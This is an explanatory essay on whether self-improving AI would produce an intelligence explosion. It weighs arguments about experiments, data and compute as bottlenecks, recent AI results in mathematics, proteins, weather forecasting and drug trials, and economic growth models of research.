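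Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be on the superintelligence's list. That would already be an achievement, since, as he points out in *Einstein's Arrogance*, picking one candidate out of a hundred million takes about 27 bits of evidence before anyone sets out to confirm it. But a theory on a list has little practical use until data favour it over its rivals, and titotal seems right that the apple video would not do that. titotal thinks an AI could work out physics far faster than people did from the same experiments, but not without them. The amount of unused data is therefore a poor guide to how long thinking can go on without new observations, because the data also have to bear on the open question.

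Yudkowsky's best real example is Einstein's discovery of general relativity. In *Einstein's Speed*, also from 2008, he argues that Einstein inferred the law of gravity mainly from the character of known physical laws, and used Mercury's orbit only to check his answer. Without Einstein, physicists might have spent decades adding corrections for starlight bent by the Sun and for clocks on aeroplanes before anyone found the simple theory that explains both effects.

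This account is slightly oversimplified. Yudkowsky writes that Einstein made no mistakes that would have required further experimental evidence to correct. Einstein needed no new evidence, but observations that were already decades old did help to correct him. He later gave the wrong figure for Mercury, from the 1913 test, as one of his reasons for abandoning his earlier theory. Yudkowsky also warns that history records whoever got to the truth first on little evidence, and that armchair reasoning has often failed. He advises against relying on it unless experiments are very costly or dangerous.

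By 2013, Yudkowsky was distinguishing between fields limited by thinking and fields limited by instruments. Doubling the speed of astronomers, he wrote, might just leave them twice as frustrated about telescope time. He suggests checking whether a field's instruments sit idle overnight. Most laboratories close so that people can sleep, which suggests that instruments are not their main constraint, whereas observatories and colliders schedule every minute. This test misses delays from processes that continue overnight, such as the growth of a cell culture. It also puts AI companies closer to observatories than to ordinary laboratories, because they keep their chips busy day and night, although better algorithms can reduce the computing each trial needs.

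Yudkowsky expects investment to go to whatever is scarce, so fast thinkers would work on getting faster instruments. He grants that building instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, and compares the delay to the delayed neutrons in the Chicago chain reaction, but he still expects the total wait to look fairly short from outside. He wrote that if thinking alone could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction in 2020, after training on structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This counts only slightly against Yudkowsky, because he had a far more capable system in mind.

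### Chollet's moving bottleneck

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent by improving its brain alone, because intelligence also depends on a body, an environment, a culture and tools. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology.

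François Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion depends mostly on the premise that when one part of a self-improving system gets better, another part becomes a bottleneck. His main evidence is science, which he says has made only linear progress despite better tools and far more researchers. In an interview on the AI Podcast, he adds that significant experiments need increasingly expensive equipment because scientists have already run the easier ones. He also acknowledges that none of this is a mathematical proof.

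The bottleneck premise limits the speed of progress but sets no final level, since linear progress can continue indefinitely. It also supports the phase argument only weakly, because Chollet describes science as moving at a steady pace rather than in bursts.

Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. One of his main objections is that needing some experience is different from needing a lot. He gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. A forecaster who started with no idea of the bias, and has since seen M heads and N tails, should put the probability of heads on the next flip at

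(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, this rule does nearly as well after a couple of hundred flips as a forecaster who knew the figure from the start. So a general method can catch up with a specialised one after fairly little experience. But more intelligence would not greatly reduce the number of flips needed. After 200 flips, the estimate is still typically off by about three percentage points, and halving that error takes about 800 flips in total.

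Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself in three days to play the board game Go far better than any human. It learned quickly because it could play millions of games against itself in that time, not because it needed few games. The example therefore gives some reason to expect fast progress in AI research, but much less reason to expect it in biology, where trials take longer.

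Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In response, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. Without changing how they work, the researchers could get that speedup only if they currently spend less than 2% of their time waiting for computers, which is hard to believe when some training runs last months. Yudkowsky assumes that they would switch to smaller, quicker trials, but he gives no evidence of how much they could learn from those.

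They disagree less about the history of science. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies. If he is right, AIs doing research could avoid much of the problem. But if progress has been linear because scientists are running out of easy experiments, AIs will run out of them too.

### Thorstad on harder ideas

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against the more ambitious claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that such acceleration would follow. He points out that fast growth often levels off. For example, a famous 1960 model of population growth implied that the number of people would become infinite by 2026, but population growth has since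 slowed.

The most important of Thorstad's five reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not the researcher. This supports the second premise only in part. In his account, returns fall as discoveries accumulate, which could also happen in pure mathematics, where researchers don't have to wait for instruments.

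Falling returns limit the speed of research but need not prevent it from accelerating, as in the toy model of AI workers writing papers. In Thorstad's own example of chip-making, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving exponentially because companies put in far more people and money. Whether self-improving AI could supply enough extra effort itself is an empirical question. Thorstad allows that falling returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, so a short period of acceleration is possible even if he is right.

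The bottlenecks he describes also limit the speed of improvement. If engineers can eliminate nine-tenths of a program's running time but can't shorten the rest, the program will run at most ten times as fast. Physical constraints, such as transistors only about ten atoms across, limit how intelligent AI can eventually become, though they don't show how close it is to that limit. He also says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is a reason to start out sceptical, and a stronger one against a thousandfold increase in intelligence than against a few rounds of acceleration, but it doesn't limit how fast or how far AI can improve.

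His remaining reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But each extra 400 points on chess's Elo scale multiplies the odds in a player's favour by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, linear gains don't establish much about how fast intelligence could grow or what level it could reach.

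Thorstad is more convincing about the proportionality thesis, the assumption missing from Good's argument. Chalmers defends it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy improvements. It can't show that returns wouldn't diminish over many rounds of improvement.

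### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, looks for a position between these extremes. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he uses the economic idea of marginal returns to consider how much extra intelligence helps when other inputs stay the same. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on his argument, lists his five limiting factors: experiments take time, some problems need new data, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws set hard limits.

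The need for time, data and human cooperation mostly limits the speed of progress. Physical laws limit how far progress can eventually go, and complexity can too, since no amount of intelligence would produce a detailed weather forecast for a day six months away. Amodei's argument relies most on the premise that inputs other than intelligence are scarce at first. He expects intelligence to find ways around these shortages over time, even if they never disappear completely.

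Amodei's 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines millions of copies of a "powerful AI", each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His definition of powerful AI, which he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He expects these copies to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. A tenfold speedup from that much extra thinking implies steeply falling returns, but progress would still be far from stalling.

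Amodei thinks most progress in biology has come from a small number of techniques for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. So he largely accepts that discoveries in biology follow new instruments, but he believes thinking could bring the next instrument much sooner. He bases the tenfold figure on his own judgement as a former biologist, not on a model.

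In a footnote on recursive self-improvement, he expects powerful AI to help create even more powerful AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people might imagine because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the pace of progress. However, he is writing there about scientific progress outside AI, and he expects AI itself to keep getting smarter quickly. AI research could therefore accelerate for some time while biologists were still waiting for their experiments to finish.

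## Recent AI results in fields that need different amounts of new measurement

If observation limits research, AI should most speed up fields where researchers can check answers without measuring anything new. Mathematicians need no new measurements. Protein scientists and weather forecasters have decades of existing measurements, while drug developers must collect new ones from patients before they can sell a drug. Comparing AI's recent results in these four fields is a rough test of the phase argument, because the AI systems differed and their developers chose problems that looked solvable.

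### Mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do, at least if a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

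OpenAI's researchers set groups of agents to work on several famous problems on 1 September. About 100 agents solved a problem related to Navier–Stokes, about fluids without friction, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems, gave them that solution and shared the most useful ideas between groups. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. A different model took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

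If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, as much as 440 people working full time for a year. The work took less than four days because no agent had to wait for an outside experiment. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

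The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and the proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been developing since about 2021. The two mathematicians combined infinitely many layers of fluid motion, each harmless by itself, into a flow that reaches infinite speed. Their construction needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the agents found a way to make it smooth. The proof depended on an idea that people had taken years to develop, rather than on a new instrument.

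Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI to extend the same strategy for most of a year, though progress was slow until August. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but it cannot rule out that data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The 88 hours therefore leave out much earlier work, and possibly some of Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

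The mathematician Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes two proofs that followed in November. Buckmaster and Alpöge, with heavy use of AI, proved that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Tao expects people to need some time to digest this second proof, which is enormous and exists only in Lean.

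Understanding a proof still takes calendar time, even when finding it does not. This doesn't necessarily slow AI down, because a program can build on a checked theorem that no person understands. But in a September post, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians value hard problems partly for the methods they develop while attempting them, so counting solved problems may overstate progress.

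Even so, it is clear that thinking achieved a great deal here without new measurements. It is harder to judge how quickly the returns to more thinking fall. OpenAI also tried the other open Millennium Prize problems, then moved agents off them without announcing a solution.

### Old measurements of proteins and storms

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists often need months or years of laboratory work to determine one shape. DeepMind trained its program AlphaFold on about 170,000 known shapes from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that opened in 1971. AlphaFold also compares the amino acid sequences of related proteins from different species. Amino acids that touch each other often change together as proteins evolve, so the sequences contain clues about the shape. AlphaFold was much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences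 to compare.

In 2020, the organisers of a long-running contest tested AlphaFold on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its predictions were roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements, with a median score of about 92 out of 100. DeepMind's researchers had worked on it for about four years, and the final training had taken a few weeks at most. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

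The archive probably held enough shapes to train AlphaFold by about 2000. It had about 10,000 by then, and OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold, was nearly as accurate when trained on that many as on the full set, at least early in training. But researchers in 2000 lacked AlphaFold's algorithm, its chips and most of the sequences it compares, so they were waiting partly for ideas and partly for data and instruments.

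Recent gains in hurricane forecasting came from old weather records rather than from advances in the mathematics of fluids. Tao wrote that settling the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how people model the weather. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model, published in *Nature* in August, whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. At the pace of the past 20 years, forecasters would have needed about a decade to improve that much.

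Google DeepMind trained its tropical storm model on nearly 20 terabytes of data about the global atmosphere and on records of nearly 5,000 storms. The world has roughly 85 tropical storms a year, so that many take about 60 years to occur. But because the records already existed, the company could test the model on storms from 2023 and 2024 without waiting for new ones.

The result also surprised forecasters, who had thought that they needed a very fine grid to predict a storm's strength. But WeatherNext's grid squares are 28 kilometres across, and its developers don't yet fully understand why it does so well. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI weather models predict storms' paths well but persistently underestimate how strong the storms get.

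WeatherNext can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, but each forecast must start from measurements of the current atmosphere. Nobody can check how well it predicts next year's storms until those storms happen.

AlphaFold and WeatherNext are both evidence against the premise that more thinking soon stops yielding new knowledge from existing data. But people had been collecting data in both fields for decades, and AI may have already learned what it can from those data, while new data accumulate slowly. The evidence against the premise would be much stronger if a later model improved forecast accuracy by another decade's worth of progress using the same storm records.

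### Trials on people

AI has shortened the search for new drugs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a drug target for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and to design a molecule that acts on that target. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, this took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years. The drug, now called rentosertib, entered its first trial in 2021. Five years later, US regulators have not approved it or any other AI-discovered drug.

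Testing drugs on people takes a median of 8.3 years, according to another review, *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. If AI cut discovery from 4.5 years to 1.5 but testing took as long as before, the total would fall from 12.8 years to 9.8, making the whole process only about 1.3 times as fast. Even instant discovery would make it only about 1.5 times as fast.

AI could also help by finding drugs that are more likely to succeed. ProMarket cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. In phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety on a small group, 80% to 90% of them succeeded, compared with about half of drugs in the past. In phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug seems to work in patients, only about 40% succeeded, which is typical.

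The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that this is because success in phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule, while success in phase 2 depends on whether the researchers were right about the disease. This fits the phase argument, because AI can learn from abundant data how to make molecules with suitable properties but has much less data on what helps patients. However, the samples are small, and some of the phase 1 advantage may not come from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* notes an argument that most AI-derived programmes deal with well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

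If phase 1 success rose from 50% to 85%, while 40% of drugs still passed phase 2 and 58% still passed phase 3, the share passing all three would rise from about 12% to 20%. Companies would get more drugs through trials from the same number of candidates, but each drug would take just as long to test.

Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* makes this distinction in reply to Amodei, who had speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Experiments on rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs so well that 84% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with an average of 58% across diseases. Yet these trials still typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough bones to break.

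Some of the delay comes from institutions rather than biology. Researchers could run shorter trials if regulators accepted bone density as a substitute for counting fractures. Teslo writes that the effort to get it accepted took 12 years, mainly because companies held the data separately, nobody had much incentive to pay for the work and the approval process was slow. AI can already help choose trial sites, find patients and draft documents. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) describes one company, Formation Bio, that is using AI to speed up trials.

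So far, the figures don't show that drug trials are generally getting shorter. Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* reports that trial timelines have grown by more than a third over the past decade, even as AI shortened discovery. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, zasocitinib is the closest to becoming the first approved AI drug, with a US decision due in early 2027. Its status as an AI drug is disputable because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Most drugs now finishing trials entered them well before the latest AI models existed, so any effect of those models would take years to appear in these figures.

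### METR's figures on the rate of discovery

Famous cases can't show whether a whole field has sped up. METR's August 2026 note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* uses public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to check whether the rate of discovery has risen since January 2026.

METR found a sharp rise in disclosed security flaws. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026, and METR could corroborate that AI had found 18 of those. Microsoft was disclosing flaws at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate, although few of its records credit AI. The number of flaws known to have been used by attackers grew much more slowly. Severe flaws also increased, though generally less than minor ones. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws from notable organisations in June, more than three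 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April.

In mathematics, METR found a likely rise but had trouble measuring it. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though some may contain little of value. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists. In August, METR called this weak evidence, but the later Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs strengthened it considerably.

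METR examined seven records of progress in algorithms and saw no clear acceleration in any. One tracks the chess program Stockfish, whose strength on fixed hardware has risen by about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. Two others come from contests to train small AI models as fast as possible.

AI agents collected METR's data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. The records also measure different things, since every new security flaw counts, however easy it was to find, while a new speed record has to beat every earlier one. The rate of discovery for algorithms could therefore look flat even if researchers were doing much more useful work.

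None of these discoveries requires measurements from outside a computer, so the need for such measurements can't explain why the rates differ. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws, that some tasks may suit language models better, and that AI companies may keep their algorithms secret. It also suspects that some of the records are too poor to show a rise.

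### Cheap checking as a rival explanation

AI might do well in mathematics because answers are easy to check, rather than because mathematicians don't need measurements. Developers can train a model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. Users can then have the model generate thousands of answers and keep one that passes.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) supports this explanation. When progress was easy to verify, agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they did much worse on other work. According to a March finding in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Maintainers need time and judgement, but no laboratory, to decide whether code is worth keeping.

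The same difference appears within mathematics. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it gives mathematicians useful new ideas. AI has become very fast at finding proofs that Lean accepts. Neither kind of check requires new measurements, so only the effort of checking can explain why AI has progressed less at finding proofs with useful new ideas.

However, the two explanations predict much the same order for the four fields, because checking is often expensive when it requires new measurements. AlphaFold's developers could check its answers against protein shapes that laboratories had already measured, and WeatherNext's developers could check its forecasts against past storms. A drug's developers must run a new trial to check whether it works. Osteoporosis research suggests that the wait for trial results can remain long even when researchers usually predict them correctly.

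The explanations differ more on how a stall would end. According to the phase argument, researchers would need new data or instruments. If the problem is that results are hard to check, someone could end the stall by inventing an easier check, and better thinking would help with that. Lean is an example of such a check in mathematics. In medicine, a reliable early sign that a drug works would shorten trials, but researchers would first have to observe many patients to learn whether they could trust it.

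### AI research on this scale

AI researchers can make most of their observations on computers, which puts their field closer to mathematics than to medicine. But the time needed to test an idea varies enormously. In one contest that METR examined, entrants train a program to recognise images with 94% accuracy, and the acknowledged record for training time is about two seconds. Training a new top model takes months, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

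Under either explanation, AI should have sped up progress in these small contests, because they have quick checks and need nothing from outside. By August, it had not clearly done so. AI holds the image-recognition record, but its improvement was not unusually large by historical standards. In a similar contest for language models, AI's five credited contributions made up a fairly small share of the progress. Earlier contestants may have found most of the easy improvements. Those diminishing returns would differ from the kind in the phase argument, because anyone can run a new experiment at any time.

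Some progress may also be hidden from the public. METR thinks AI companies are plausibly making algorithmic discoveries that they don't disclose, and Anthropic limits how much its Fable 5 model will help outsiders develop leading language models. Controlled tests of AI on machine-learning research avoid this problem.

Quick checks may cover only a small part of AI research. In one discovery that a company has disclosed, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs and tests them automatically, sped up an operation used in training the company's Gemini models by 23%. That operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so training became just 1% shorter.

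## Growth models in which experiments are scarce

Economists who study whether research can keep up its pace start by modelling how new ideas depend on research effort and past discoveries. In the simplest models of AI research, effort consists only of labour, and AI can supply as much labour as its chips allow. When a model adds experimental compute as a second input, the result depends heavily on how well thinking can substitute for experiments.

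### The law of idea production

The economist Charles Jones proposed the usual form of the law in 1995. For AI research, with A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, it is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1 − β).

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to add researchers at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they partly duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency,

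δ R^λ / A^β,

which falls as A rises unless research effort grows too.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, as in the toy model of AI workers writing papers, R grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Economists often write the ratio λ/β, the returns to research, as r, which is why the break-even point is r = 1. When λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. With r = 3, each takes 37% less time, so a first doubling of one month is followed by doublings of 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days.

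Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over research, using data from years when people did the work. If efficiency grew at a steady rate, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubled every six months while effort doubled every year, r would be 2.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in the 2025 Forethought report that contains the toy model. For image recognition, Epoch AI had put r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for four other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson thought the true value of r could be up to twice as high, because better ways of using a trained model multiply the gains from better training. They allowed for perhaps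 another factor of two because measures of efficiency miss some new abilities. Their best guess for r was about 1 to 4.

But that guess is based on years when the supply of chips was growing quickly. Some of the progress may have come from the extra experiments, and researchers may have been finding easy improvements at each new scale of computing. For a world with fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson cut their estimate to about 0.5 to 2, with the lower values applying if progress needs large experiments. The range spans 1 and the adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, so the estimate does little more than make acceleration plausible.

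In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite newer central estimates of r, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Eth and Davidson are co-authors, so this is not an independent second opinion. If r stayed at those levels after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. The second condition is important because a shortage of experiments would be such a bottleneck.

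### Experiments as a second input

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. With E for experimental compute and L for research labour, both set to 1 today, research effort is

R = [w E^ρ + (1 − w) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here w is the weight on experiments and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^w L^(1 − w).

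If labour and compute have equal weights and compute stays fixed, the effect of multiplying labour by 100 depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2 times its old level. At an elasticity of 1, it rises to √100, or 10 times its old level. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30 times its old level.

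When the elasticity is below 1, there is a ceiling that no amount of labour can exceed. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), which rises very steeply as the elasticity approaches 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
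| 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

At an elasticity of 0.83, experiments are a bottleneck, since even infinite labour would make research only 32 times as fast. But this limit is far off, because a company would need about 14,000 times as much labour to get halfway there. With 100 times as much labour, its research would be 6 times as fast, compared with 10 times at an elasticity of 1.

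A large increase in labour is plausible. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does research at an expert level, if it needs about as much computing power to run as today's AI, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. A thousandfold increase in labour would make research about 2 times as fast at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 10 times at 0.83 and 32 times at 1.

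However, AI researchers also run on chips, and a chip cannot run a researcher and an experiment at the same time. Suppose a company moved half of its experimental compute to running AI researchers. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling would fall from 2 to 1, so the company would gain nothing, however many researchers it ran. At an elasticity of 0.83, the ceiling would still be 16.

Equal weights are only a convenient choice, and the ceiling depends heavily on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.83, it is 243 if experiments have a weight of one third and under 8 if they have a weight of two thirds. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input, so the share is a guide to the weight. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third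 of the cost of training models. If the rest were a fair measure of experiments, their weight would be nearer two thirds, which implies the lower ceiling. But the rest also includes final training runs, so it is only a rough measure.

Even if the ceiling on speed is distant, acceleration may not last until research reaches it. If labour grows in step with efficiency and experiments stay fixed, then at an elasticity of 1 with equal weights, doubling efficiency multiplies research effort by only √2. Progress then accelerates only if the returns to research, r, are above 2 rather than 1. At an elasticity of 0.83, the threshold also starts at 2, but it reaches 3.5 by the time labour has grown 100-fold, which is higher than most estimates of r. So the loop could start to slow down well short of the ceiling, even if AI makes research several times as fast.

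Extra chips have a different effect in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026). In its basic model, more compute speeds up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself. That depends on a "reproduction number", which compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how quickly research is getting harder. If the number is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Compute doesn't affect this number because it multiplies the whole pace of progress, much as it does at an elasticity of 1. When the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of experiments weakens the boost from better AI, and more chips would restore some of it. Burtsev allows for this separately, by letting experimental capacity limit how much of each gain reaches the next system.

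Burtsev's model can also produce bursts. If research gets steadily harder as an approach to AI nears its limit, the reproduction number can start above 1 and fall below it partway. It can rise again if someone finds a new approach that moves the limit. The record would look like the one the phase argument predicts, but the stall would come from an exhausted approach, and a new idea might end it without a new instrument.

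### The objection that machine learning is empirical

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) begins with a sceptic's objection. Machine learning is empirical, so researchers must run experiments to learn what works, and experiments take compute. Better researchers can use that compute more cleverly, but only up to a point. After that, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find and each new one takes more experiments. This resembles the phase argument, with trial runs in place of telescopes, but it predicts a gradual slowdown rather than a stall followed by a burst.

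Epoch AI made the objection more precise by borrowing an elasticity of about 0.7 from research on labour and capital in US manufacturing. With equal weights, this gives a ceiling of about 6. Davidson has several replies.

**Estimates from other industries may not transfer.** Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while AI could change that ratio by a factor of thousands. Davidson is right that we can't confidently extend the formula that far. But the true ceiling could be lower than the manufacturing figure implies, as well as higher.

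Davidson's better point is that estimates over longer periods are higher. Jones has suggested that people need time to invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because they would have to test the new methods on the same scarce chips.

He also objects that the estimates account for more workers but not for smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at the company were as good as the best one instead of the median one, and their median answer was six times. But if skill only counts as extra labour, it can't raise the ceiling, which already allows for infinite labour. Smarter researchers can raise it only if they learn more from each experiment.

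**Researchers could run smaller experiments.** OpenAI's predictions about GPT-4 show that researchers can learn something about large training runs from small ones. A sceptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even as the number of experiments of nearly that size that the world could run fell, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

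This is a good answer to the strict version of the sceptic's claim. It doesn't show what would happen with fixed compute, because total compute and the number of researchers both rose steeply over the same years. There is also some evidence that small trials miss part of the gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first and longest stage of training improved about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the largest scale. Over five years, that would come to a factor of about 8 at small scale and nearly 100 at the largest. In Davidson's favour, the largest run would stop growing if the supply of chips did, so the gap in scale between it and small trials would at least stop widening.

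**AI could choose experiments better.** In the production function, learning three times as much from each experiment has the same effect as tripling the compute, so at an elasticity of 0.83 the ceiling would rise from 32 to 96. This gain is large but happens only once. Even a perfect researcher needs some minimum number of experiments, as the example of the thousand hypotheses showed, so better selection would delay the bottleneck but not remove it.

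**Experiments could become more efficient.** This is Davidson's strongest reply, because the gain grows as AI improves itself. Research needs experiments rather than compute as such, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency can double both the number of experiments and the supply of labour. Research effort then doubles too, and the threshold for acceleration returns to r = 1 whatever the elasticity.

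The reply works fully only if experiments of the old size stay useful. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^q. If old sizes remain just as informative, q is 1. If researchers always need the largest experiments that their chips allow, q is 0. When the elasticity is below 1 and labour has become abundant, experiments set the pace, and progress accelerates only if

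r × q > 1.

If r is 1.9, q must be above about 0.53, and if r is 1.2, q must be above 0.83. If q is 0, no finite r is enough. Similarly, Chan and colleagues find that the limited data available suggest software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They consider it unclear whether experiments do have to grow that way.

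Davidson argues that some estimates imply implausibly low ceilings on how much AI could speed up research. An elasticity of 0.5 means that trillions of superintelligent researchers, using today's chips, could only double the pace of progress. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, Davidson finds any ceiling below a 10-fold speed-up implausible, and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. This argument is useful against the most pessimistic estimates but weaker against a ceiling of 10 or 20, because people who have never had such help can't easily judge when more of it would stop speeding up their work.

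**Some improvements need few experiments.** A company can improve the software around a finished model, or how it prompts the model, without a long training run. Davidson thinks compute is a decisive bottleneck only if it blocks every such route. But the routes also have to keep yielding gains. If one of them gives a quick tenfold improvement and then no more, self-improvement must again wait for training runs.

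Davidson concludes that the elasticity for AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. So even Davidson thinks such an explosion is less likely than not, though much smaller accelerations would still matter. If labour also grew 100,000-fold, research would become 20 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83, compared with about 316 times at an elasticity of 1.

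### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

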